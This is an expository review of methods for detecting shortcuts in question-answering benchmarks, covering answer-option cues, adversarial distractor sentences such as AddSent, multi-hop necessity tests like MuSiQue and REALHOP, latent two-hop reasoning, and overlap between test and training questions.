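In the same study, average accuracy on the 2,576 questions fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent when they were asked without options. Part of this fall must come from questions that make no sense without options, such as one asking for "the true statement" about a particular molar. Chandak's group removed such questions before scoring free answers, but the medical study scored the full set, so the 31-point drop probably overstates how much the options helped.

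### Do models use the options when they can see the question?

A model that can guess the answer from the options alone may not do so when it is also given the question. Chandak and colleagues accept this, and their chemistry example illustrates it. The question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly, which is zero because the gas gains as much entropy as its surroundings lose. Their classifier chose "0" from the options alone. Gemma 3 27B, given both the question and the options, calculated only the gas's gain, 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, even though the missing unit on "0" could have led it to the right answer.

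All twelve models that Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested scored above chance when given only the answer options, but on ARC and MMLU they did far better when they also had the question. On SuperGPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered without reasoning first, though reasoning widened the gap.

In the BenchMarker audit, ten models that saw the full questions averaged 77 percent both on questions with reported shortcuts and on the rest. Removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. If the models regularly used shortcuts, one would expect them to score higher on the questions that have them, although those questions may also be harder in other ways.

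Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, provide the main evidence on the other side. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. To measure how much the options help, they first credit the model with random guesses on the questions it can't answer freely:

gain from options = accuracy with options − [free accuracy + (1 − free accuracy) ÷ number of options]

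A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly without options would reach 70 percent with four options by guessing on the rest. If it scores 90 percent with options, its gain over guessing is 20 points. Nearly every model had a positive gain, and models trained to reason before answering generally had the largest. Working out an answer and then choosing the closest option explained only about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options but wrong without them.

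Models do use the options when they can see the question, but only part of the resulting gain in score comes from shortcuts. A model can also substitute each option into an equation or rule out three options it knows are false, and both take real knowledge. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with fixed rules instead of a matching model, so they may have marked some correct answers wrong for unexpected wording, which would inflate the gain.

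They also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In questions with four options, this replaced the correct answer a quarter of the time, which made the new option the right choice. A model that had worked out the answer should then reject the other options, but DeepSeek R1 70B did so in only 58 percent of those cases. It may have been unable to answer the rest even in their original form.

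If the objection is right, the model isn't just guessing from the options, but the benchmark is still open to such guessing because a classifier could get many of the same answers from the options alone.

A multiple-choice test can limit this guessing by having the model work out its answer before it sees the options, then choose one without further reasoning. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance under this procedure. Most reasoning models can't follow it because they start reasoning again when the options appear. The Qwen3 models were an exception because the researchers could switch off the models' reasoning for the final choice.

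## Adding misleading sentences and rewording questions

As the Tarnbeck Bridge example showed, distinguishing a model that reads from one that only matches words requires changing the passage. One way is to add a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. A careful reader will still give the same answer, but a model that matches words may take its answer from the new sentence.

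Jia and Liang (2017) ran this test on SQuAD in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They say a reading model misled by a distractor suffers from overstability, meaning that it treats two sentences as equivalent even though a small difference has changed the meaning. They contrast this with the well-known oversensitivity of image recognition networks, which can misidentify a picture after pixel changes too slight for a person to notice.

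### Building a distractor

One SQuAD question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" According to the passage, two of Nikola Tesla's uncles gave him money in January 1880 to leave Gospić for Prague, so the answer is Prague. Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, makes a distractor in four steps:

1. A program alters the question so that a new answer won't contradict the passage. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881".
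2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the real one. It has a fixed list of 26 types with a false answer for each, and the one it uses here is Chicago.
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

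The result is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which goes at the end of the passage. If one ignores word endings, this distractor and the sentence about Prague each share four distinct words with the question. But the distractor is much shorter, so its Jaccard similarity to the question is 4/13, or 0.31, compared with 4/26, or 0.15, for the sentence about Prague. A program that ranked sentences by this similarity would answer Chicago.

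AddSent tests the model on each approved version, up to five per question, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder method, AddOneSent, adds one approved version at random without testing it on the model.

A third method, AddAny, ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them repeatedly. In each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 the most. This produces gibberish full of words from the question. AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words.

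The table shows F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Jia and Liang ran AddAny and AddCommon on only four of the sixteen models. For the human scores, they took the majority answer of three crowdworkers.

| | Unaltered | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models (average) | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | – | – |
| Four of these models (average) | 75.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 | 6.7 | 46.1 |
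| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | – | – |

AddSent exaggerates the effect of distractors because it keeps the worst of several attempts. A person who makes careless mistakes on 5 percent of questions would get at least one of five versions of the same question wrong 23 percent of the time, even if no distractor was misleading. On AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 29.

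The sixteen models included the logistic regression program that Rajpurkar's group published with SQuAD. AddSent cut its F1 by 54 percent and the average F1 of all sixteen models by 52 percent. The neural networks answered ordinary questions much more accurately than the logistic regression program, but most lost a similar share of their F1 when distractors were added.

### Why did the scores fall?

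The models may have been matching words. Alternatively, the new sentence could have made the passage ambiguous, or it could have been so odd that it disrupted the models for some unrelated reason.

Ambiguity explains little of the fall in model scores on these tests. Jia and Liang read 100 of the distractors that had fooled one model and found only one that contradicted the right answer. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The small drop in human scores on AddOneSent is further evidence that the passages were still clear.

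The wrong answers suggest that the models were matching surface patterns. When one of the four models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the new answer from the distractor 96.6 percent of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3 percent.

The models were also fooled less often when the distractor overlapped less with the question. In a short question, changing one word removes much of the overlap. For one model, 32.7 percent of the questions on which the distractor failed to fool it had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8 percent of those on which it was fooled. This model was also fooled less often when the original passage contained a four-word sequence from the question.

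Odd text lowers scores on its own. AddCommon, which does not deliberately use words from the question, lowered the average F1 of the four models from 75.7 to 46.1. AddAny uses the same search but can also draw on the question's words, and it lowered F1 by another 39 points. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the shared words matter when the text is already gibberish.

Jia and Liang also tested each model on sentences made to fool the others. Distractors from AddSent still worked well, with F1 between 32 and 40. Gibberish from AddAny was much less effective on models it wasn't made to fool, where F1 was usually between 45 and 61. AddAny seems to exploit quirks of individual models, while AddSent exploits a weakness that they share.

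Models make similar mistakes on unaltered passages. Pugaliya and colleagues examined 100 completely wrong answers that BERT gave on ordinary SQuAD passages. In 34 cases it chose the wrong item of the right type, such as the wrong team, and in 22 it took its answer from an irrelevant sentence that shared words with the question.

The test shows which rule the networks learned from SQuAD, not that they are incapable of reading more carefully. Every question in the first version of SQuAD has an answer in the passage, and the passages seldom contain a close imitation of the sentence that answers it. Training on them therefore does little to teach a network to reject such imitations. A network trained on a different dataset might have learned another rule.

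The average score can also understate the effect. If the crowdworkers approve no distractor for a question, the passage stays unchanged, but the question still counts towards the score. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports an exact match score of 62.7 for a baseline model on AddOneSent. The model scored 45.3 on the 728 questions that the paper classes as distracting, compared with 74.7 on the other 1,059.

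### Changing the question

Researchers can also keep the passage and change the question. If the new question has a different answer, or none, a model that still gives its old answer has ignored the words that changed.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found examples of this, though mostly for questions about images. A network correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. When the researchers replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood", the network gave the same answer to 75.6 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

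They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. Much of that accuracy did not depend on the remaining word, because the network kept 44 percent of its original accuracy with no question at all, often by guessing from the picture. These figures are therefore poor evidence about factoid questions on text, although people sometimes cite them that way.

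Mudrakarta and colleagues studied which distractors work on SQuAD. They first estimated how much each question word contributed to a network's original answer by starting from an empty question, gradually fading in the words and adding up how much each one changed the answer's probability. They then looked at 1,000 distractors for questions the network had answered correctly, of which 508 fooled it. When a distractor lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed a lot, it failed 63 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest.

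For example, on a question about who was Count of Melfi, the distractor "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the network, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. A careful reader would reject both, because a mayor isn't a count. The network apparently relied on "Melfi" and gave too little weight to the title.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning tests for the opposite fault, since the answer should stay the same. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this by back-translation, translating each question into another language and back. With three worked examples in the prompt, the F1 of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on SQuAD fell from 89.6 to 82.1. For gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, it fell from 80.0 to 66.8. Back-translation can garble a question, which may explain some of the drop.

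### Trigger phrases for who, when, where and why

AddSent's distractors use both word overlap and answer type. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, came close to isolating answer type. They looked for a single phrase that a model would pick its answer from on any question of a given kind, whatever the passage was about.

Each phrase surrounds a false answer with a few other words and punctuation marks. For "where" questions, the false answer is "new york" and the surrounding words include "where" and "area". The search starts with filler words and repeatedly replaces them with words that make the false answer more likely across many passages at once. It chooses the replacements using the internal calculations of BiDAF, one of the networks that Jia and Liang had tested.

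Wallace and colleagues put the finished phrase in front of every SQuAD passage that had a question of that kind. They then repeated the test using only the question word from each question. The table shows how often a model returned exactly the false answer. QANet is a different network that was not used in the search.

| Question | False answer | BiDAF, whole question (%) | BiDAF, question word only (%) | QANet, whole question (%) |
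|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | donald trump | 48.3 | 100 | 21.9 |
| When | january 2014 | 44.0 | 100 | 20.8 |
| Where | new york | 46.7 | 100 | 9.4 |
| Why | a violent phrase | 31.6 | 96.0 | 14.2 |

The same phrase has to work for every question of its kind, so it can't contain names and events from a particular question. The choice of false answer matters little. When the researchers replaced "donald trump" with "jeff dean" and kept the rest of the phrase, BiDAF still gave the false answer to 40.8 percent of "who" questions. Adding a false answer alone worked much less often.

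Wallace and colleagues conclude that SQuAD models rely too much on answer type and on the words next to the answer. But the phrases failed more than half the time when BiDAF was given the whole question, so the other question words did affect its answers. The phrases are also gibberish tailored to BiDAF, and they worked less often on QANet, which suggests that part of their effect is specific to BiDAF.

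### Which models do these results describe?

Jia and Liang's paper became a standard citation for the claim that neural networks don't really understand what they read. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects that many authors cite it as if it described the models of their own day. The sixteen models came before modern pretraining, in which a network learns from a huge amount of ordinary text before it sees the benchmark. Bowman gives these F1 scores:

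| Model | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (combined version) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Scores on AddSent rose from 39 to 69 out of 100 in two years. Research on the weaknesses of models tends to lag behind the models. Bowman sampled ten papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after the summer of 2019 and half studied only BERT.

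AddSent testing still lags behind current models. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports scores for ELECTRA-base, a 2020 network with only 110 million parameters. Before training on distractors, it had an exact match score of 85.5 on SQuAD and 68.9 on AddSent. These scores don't show how well the language models of 2026 would do.

Bowman also warns against reading too much into absolute scores on tests built from a model's own failures. The hard questions that Sugawara's group selected have a similar problem. AddSent does too, to a lesser degree, because it picks the sentence that hurts each model's performance most.

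The closest figures to AddSent for large language models come from a variant called AddSentDiverse. In March 2023, Ye and colleagues found that it lowered the F1 of text-davinci-003 from 89.6 to 68.0 and that of gpt-3.5-turbo from 80.7 to 58.0, again with three examples in the prompt. Moving sentences within the passage had almost no effect, so not every alteration lowered the scores. Without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo's F1 was only 55.3 even on unaltered passages, mainly because it answered in full sentences.

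*How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) found that the GPT models resisted these distractors clearly better than BERT and two similar networks trained on SQuAD. One possible reason is that a model that hasn't trained on a benchmark has had less chance to learn its shortcuts. That would fit *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which found that, among more than 350 models, those that answered from instructions or a few examples coped better with unfamiliar data than those fully trained on a benchmark.

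By 2025, ready-made distractors had become much less effective. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Distraction* that fixed templates and retrieved texts often lowered the performance of models such as GPT-4o by less than 5 percent. They therefore wrote a program that uses the model's responses to search for distractions, much as AddAny does, but with coherent text.

Longer and more plausible distractors can still lower scores substantially. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4's F1 score on multi-step questions fell by 14 points when the researchers added four misleading paragraphs.

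### Separating misleading text from extra text

Adding whole paragraphs makes the input longer, and length alone can lower a score. To control for this, researchers can add unrelated text in a separate test and compare the two drops in score. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with several models from 2025. The table shows the models' scores on MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, two benchmarks of multi-step questions that come with documents. The look-alike documents seem relevant but don't help answer the question.

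| Model | Benchmark | Nothing added | Random documents | Look-alike documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| | MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| | MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| | MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

On MultihopRAG, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3 points with random documents and 51 with look-alike documents, so the extra text alone can't explain the larger loss. DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points with random documents and only 7 with look-alikes. Someone who tested it only with look-alikes might have blamed the resemblance for a problem that irrelevant text also causes. gpt-oss-120b lost at most 5 points with either kind of document. The three models behave so differently on the same questions that a result for one is a poor guide to the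 others, or to the stronger models released since.

Gemini's large loss still doesn't prove that it matches words. A document that resembles the right one may also mislead a careful reader, especially if it makes the question ambiguous. Lee and colleagues relied on a language model to check that the distractors didn't change the right answer, which is a weaker check than having people answer the altered questions. The questions also require several facts, so a model may choose the right documents but fail to combine them.

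*EXCISE* (2026) uses a finer control to show that distracting sentences in medical exam questions influence a model's answers more than unrelated sentences do. Each question describes a patient and includes one distractor. The researchers added a sentence from another case that shared no important words with the answer options. They then blocked the model from using one sentence at a time and counted how often its answer changed. Blocking the distractor changed 31 to 42 percent of answers, compared with 10 to 14 percent for the unrelated sentence and 8 to 10 percent for an ordinary sentence of the case.

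To avoid artificial text, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) replaced SQuAD passages with later versions of the same passages from Wikipedia's edit history. They selected the hardest cases using the errors of older networks such as BERT. According to an earlier version of the work, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), leading language models also struggled with these cases, although they weren't used in the selection. Odd wording can't be the cause, since Wikipedia's editors wrote the new text for ordinary readers. But the editors didn't write it to imitate the questions, so these failures show that the models are fragile but not that they answer by matching words.

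## Checking whether multi-step questions need every step

Researchers built multi-step benchmarks partly to defeat word matching, by writing questions that no single paragraph should answer. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" One text says that the first President was Sam Nujoma, and another says that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. Nujoma's name is the bridging fact, which isn't in the question but which a reader needs to find the right successor.

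Whether a reader needs every step of a question depends on what else is in the passage. If the passage mentions only one succession, the words "who succeeded" are enough to find the answer, Pohamba.

HotpotQA is a benchmark of about 113,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In its standard form, each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight distractor paragraphs that resemble the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The intended route goes from a paragraph about the reserve, which identifies the animal as the bonobo, to a paragraph that gives the bonobo's old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a program that looks for an animal's former name will find the answer without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

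### One paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how often one paragraph is enough to answer a multi-step question. They trained BERT to read each paragraph separately, propose an answer and estimate how likely it was that the paragraph contained no answer. Their program returned the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one, so it could not combine information from two. It had an F1 of 67.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time. The type of answer each question asks for explains a good part of this score. When the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, F1 fell only to 52.1.

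People can take the same shortcut. Graduate students answered 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a bridging fact. Those who saw all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.4. The others saw the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors, but not the other supporting paragraph, and still scored 82.1.

These students could certainly combine two facts, so their scores show only that the questions seldom require it. Similarly, a model given both paragraphs may take both steps even when a question doesn't require it.

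Min and colleagues then read 100 of these bridging questions to find out why one paragraph was enough:

- In 35, the distractors were too weak. One question asks which government position an actress held, and identifies her by a film role. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any government position.
- In 26, part of the question was redundant. One asks who founded the company Kaiser Ventures and adds that the founder became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the rest.
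- Eight had only one step to begin with, such as a question about an album's release date.
- Only 27 needed both steps. The other four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first. The one-paragraph program did much worse on those that clearly need two facts, with an F1 of 54.5. That is close to chance, because most of these questions have only two possible answers.

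Replacing weak distractors with harder ones can lower a program's score without making the second paragraph necessary. The researchers replaced the weak distractors with the eight paragraphs, out of 50 candidates for each question, that their program rated most likely to contain the answer. The program's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. But when they retrained it on questions with similar distractors, F1 recovered to 60.1, still without combining paragraphs. A benchmark's makers can therefore learn little from such a drop unless they also retrain the program.

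### One sentence at a time, or no passage at all

Chen and Durrett (2019) used a stricter version of this test in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*. Their networks score each sentence separately and pick the one most likely to contain the answer. They ran the test on HotpotQA and WikiHop. WikiHop is the part of QAngaroo on which BiDAF did nearly as well with only the first word of a question as with the whole question.

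The better network picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2 percent of HotpotQA questions and 66.1 percent of WikiHop questions, compared with 5 or 6 percent for random picks. It succeeded on 88.0 percent of questions in SQuAD, where few questions need more than one sentence.

One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended solution is to identify the company as the Oberoi Group from one sentence, then find its location, Delhi, in another. But the sentence about Delhi also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a system can find it by word overlap without taking the first step. The first step was also unnecessary in the bonobo question, but because of the answer type.

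As on SQuAD, finding the sentence that contains the answer is easier than giving the answer. Chen and Durrett point out that some HotpotQA sentences contain several plausible answers, and that choosing between them requires information from elsewhere. Their percentages therefore overstate how many questions a program that reads one sentence at a time could answer.

WikiHop comes with answer options, and a network given only the question and the options answered correctly 59.7 percent of the time. Three published systems that also used the passages scored between 56.0 and 64.8 percent. The options' types often reveal the answer. In one question about a person's employer, for example, the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only option that could employ anyone.

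HotpotQA normally has no options, so Chen and Durrett made a multiple-choice version by adding nine random names from the passages to each right answer. A network without the passages scored 68.0 percent on it, and two networks with the passages scored 68.8 and 70.0. Random names are easy to rule out, which makes this version easier than a well-written test. The options also affected what the networks learned. One of the two networks with the passages scored 76.0 percent on the same options when it was trained to copy answers from the text instead of choosing among options.

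### Keeping the supporting facts apart

A program that reads only one paragraph at a time can show that a benchmark has a shortcut, but not how much of a stronger model's score the shortcut could explain. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) developed a test for this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* They use the term "disconnected reasoning", or DiRe, for reaching an answer without connecting the supporting facts.

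Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives the year of India's independence. The test has three steps:

1. Remove the Cold War paragraph and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the one about India and record the same things.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers.

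If the model confidently answers "India" in step 1, perhaps because no other paragraph mentions a country's independence, it passes without being given the two facts together. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n supporting facts into two groups, so three facts can be divided in three ways and four facts in seven. A question counts as solvable by disconnected reasoning if any division gives the right answer, so longer questions have more chances of being answered correctly by luck.

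XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but Trivedi and colleagues estimated that only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. A much simpler recurrent network got roughly as many points from connecting facts, although its total score was lower. They concluded that most of the progress on HotpotQA had come from better disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the facts.

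That may underestimate XLNet, which might still have connected the facts when it had both, so the 17.5 points are closer to a minimum than an exact measurement. The researchers also acknowledge that their test penalises a model for what it already knows. A model that has learned when the Cold War began can connect that date to India's independence even after the Cold War paragraph is removed. This is a serious problem when testing modern language models, though a minor one for small networks.

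They also made the shortcut less useful by adding copies of each question with one supporting paragraph missing, and giving credit only to a model that recognised which copies could not be answered. This lowered the best F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

### Building MuSiQue to require each step

The same group then built a benchmark with this test in mind. *MuSiQue* includes a calculation that shows why longer questions don't solve the problem by themselves. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all k steps with probability pᵏ. If it can also guess the last step without the earlier ones, with probability r, that chance doesn't shrink as k grows. With p = 0.9, a model completes two steps 81 percent of the time and four steps 66 percent of the time. If r is 0.7, skipping to the last step therefore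 works less often than completing every step on two-step questions, but more often on four-step questions.

To keep r low, Trivedi and colleagues assembled their questions from single-step questions in SQuAD, Natural Questions and three other datasets. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that appears in the other, such as "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" They then tested each half with trained networks:

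- They gave a network the first question without its passage, and discarded the question if the network could answer it.
- They deleted the bridging name from the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ...?", and supplied the right paragraph with nine others. If a network could still find the answer, they generally discarded the question.

Only 26.5 percent of the second questions survived. The team linked the surviving pairs into chains of two to four steps, and crowdworkers turned each chain into one question. The final set has about 25,000 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractor paragraphs come from texts that support other questions, so a model can't recognise them by their style or subject. The team also kept single-step questions, their answers and their paragraphs from appearing in both the training and test data.

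The table gives F1 scores on MuSiQue and two older benchmarks, using training sets of equal size.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Supporting facts kept apart | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| One paragraph at a time | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

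Comparing one weak benchmark with another can be misleading. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a one-paragraph model had an F1 of 60.1, and a model that never saw the question had 50.1. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, nevertheless concludes that many of its questions need several steps, after reporting that a one-step BERT scored 8.7 points lower on it than on HotpotQA.

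Both the filter and the careful division of the data lowered the one-paragraph model's F1 on MuSiQue, which was 32.0. Without the filter, it would have been 59.2. With an ordinary random split into training and test questions, it would have been 85.1, and a model that wasn't given the question would have scored 69.5.

The filter missed some questions. When the team reran it on the finished questions, using networks trained on MuSiQue itself, about a fifth of the second-step questions failed. A harder version of MuSiQue pairs each question with a copy that lacks a needed fact, and gives no credit to a model that misjudges either one. On that version, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best multi-step model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

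### What the language models of 2026 need

Language models can still take the shortcuts that Min's group described. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) asked a model which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in and gave it a single paragraph saying that the city of Greenfield is in Hancock County. The model correctly answered "Hancock County", but it couldn't answer when they asked where Dismore was born.

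To measure how often models need the evidence for each step, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, took the questions that a model answered correctly with the full text, removed the evidence for one step at a time and counted how often the model then failed. A two-step question scores 50 percent if the model fails without the evidence for one step but succeeds without the evidence for the other. They call the average score across these questions the behavioral necessity rate. As a control, they removed a similar amount of unrelated text. The table shows averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

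| Benchmark | Accuracy, full text (%) | Unrelated text removed (%) | One step's evidence removed (%) | Necessity rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |

Matching on answer type can't account for rates this low. A model that relied only on the text containing the answer would fail whenever that text was missing, which would give HotpotQA a rate of about 50 percent. The observed 16.6 percent means that the models often answered correctly without that text. They may sometimes have guessed between two options or found the answer elsewhere in the passage, but they most likely remembered facts from Wikipedia. MuSiQue had been checked for this, but with networks that could recall far less.

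Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to close both routes. They gave the people and things in each question invented names and added complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript now in the Harbor Museum, and his nephew wrote one now in the West Museum. Looking only for a museum isn't enough to identify the right answer.

The necessity rate rose from 27.4 to 94.4 percent. In a smaller comparison of 73 questions, the invented names and rewritten evidence raised it from 23 to 58 percent, and the competing chains raised it to 91 percent. The three models still answered 68.5 to 83.5 percent of the rebuilt questions correctly, so they can usually combine the steps when a question requires it, despite their low necessity rate on the original MuSiQue. About two-thirds of their wrong answers came from the end of a competing chain.

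The researchers note that even a high rate shows only that a correct answer depends on the evidence, not how the model used that evidence internally.

Yun and colleagues also gave MuSiQue questions invented facts and competing chains. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match score fell from 59.1 to 50.9 with the invented facts alone and to 47.7 with both changes. The lower scores show that the questions became harder, but they don't show that answering them requires every step.

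### Two steps from memory

Researchers also ask language models multi-step questions without giving them a passage. A model that writes out its reasoning can recall one fact and then use it to recall the next, so the stricter test is to make it answer immediately, without those written steps. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that models frequently skip the intermediate step by using a direct association between the first and last items in the chain.

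A model could answer "Who married the performer of 'Imagine'?" by recalling that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. It could also skip the intermediate step if it had learned to connect "Imagine" directly with "Yoko Ono" from articles that mention both. Researchers can try to exclude questions whose starting entity and answer appear together in the training text, but Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that searching a whole training corpus for such links is hard. According to earlier research they cite, memorised answers explain most, but not all, of the success on questions about real facts.

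They avoided the problem by training four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also included worked examples of two-step questions about other invented couples. After training, the models could recall each fact, and could usually combine two facts if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer questions such as where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance.

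The models could still combine two invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traces many such failures to the way extra training stores a new fact. About half of the time, three smaller models successfully combined facts they had already learned. Their success rate fell to about 30 percent after extra training had replaced one fact in the chain. Shi then replaced the model's internal representation of the bridging entity with the one it forms when that entity's name appears in an ordinary sentence. This roughly doubled one model's success rate, so the model could still take the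 second step. Testing with invented facts rules out remembered links, but it can underestimate a model's ability.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, again used real facts but combined unrelated ones. One question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. The table shows how often models answered correctly without writing any steps.

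| Model | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

For the two newer models, these figures come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which let the models do more computation before answering. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 percent of the two-step questions correctly. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but acknowledges a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

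## Separating remembered answers from answers found in the text

The models that Tao and colleagues tested often answered HotpotQA questions without the text that contained the answer, most likely because they remembered the facts. Such an answer comes from neither reading nor matching. A model may remember an answer for one of three reasons:

- Its training data contained the same question, perhaps in slightly different words.
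- Its training data contained the answer, but with other questions, so the model may be choosing from a stock of familiar answers.
- Its training data contained the fact in ordinary text, as it does for most well-known facts.

Repeated questions are a flaw in almost any benchmark. Knowing a fact from ordinary text is a problem only in a reading test, where it lets a model answer without using the passage. A closed-book test is supposed to measure that knowledge.

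### Repeated questions and answers

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, counted repeated questions and answers in the open-domain versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and in WebQuestions, a smaller set of questions from a search engine. In all three benchmarks, no test question appears word for word in the training set.

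A program could find repeated answers by normalising and comparing the reference answers, but finding repeated questions required human judgement. For each of 1,000 test questions per benchmark, annotators looked at up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer and marked any that asked the same thing. Two annotators who labelled the same 100 examples agreed on 93.

| Benchmark | Question also in training set (%) | Answer also in training set (%) |
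|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 71.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| WebQuestions | 27.5 | 57.9 |

TriviaQA's high answer overlap is partly due to its long lists of acceptable answers. It lists an average of 13.7 per question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, so a chance match is more likely.

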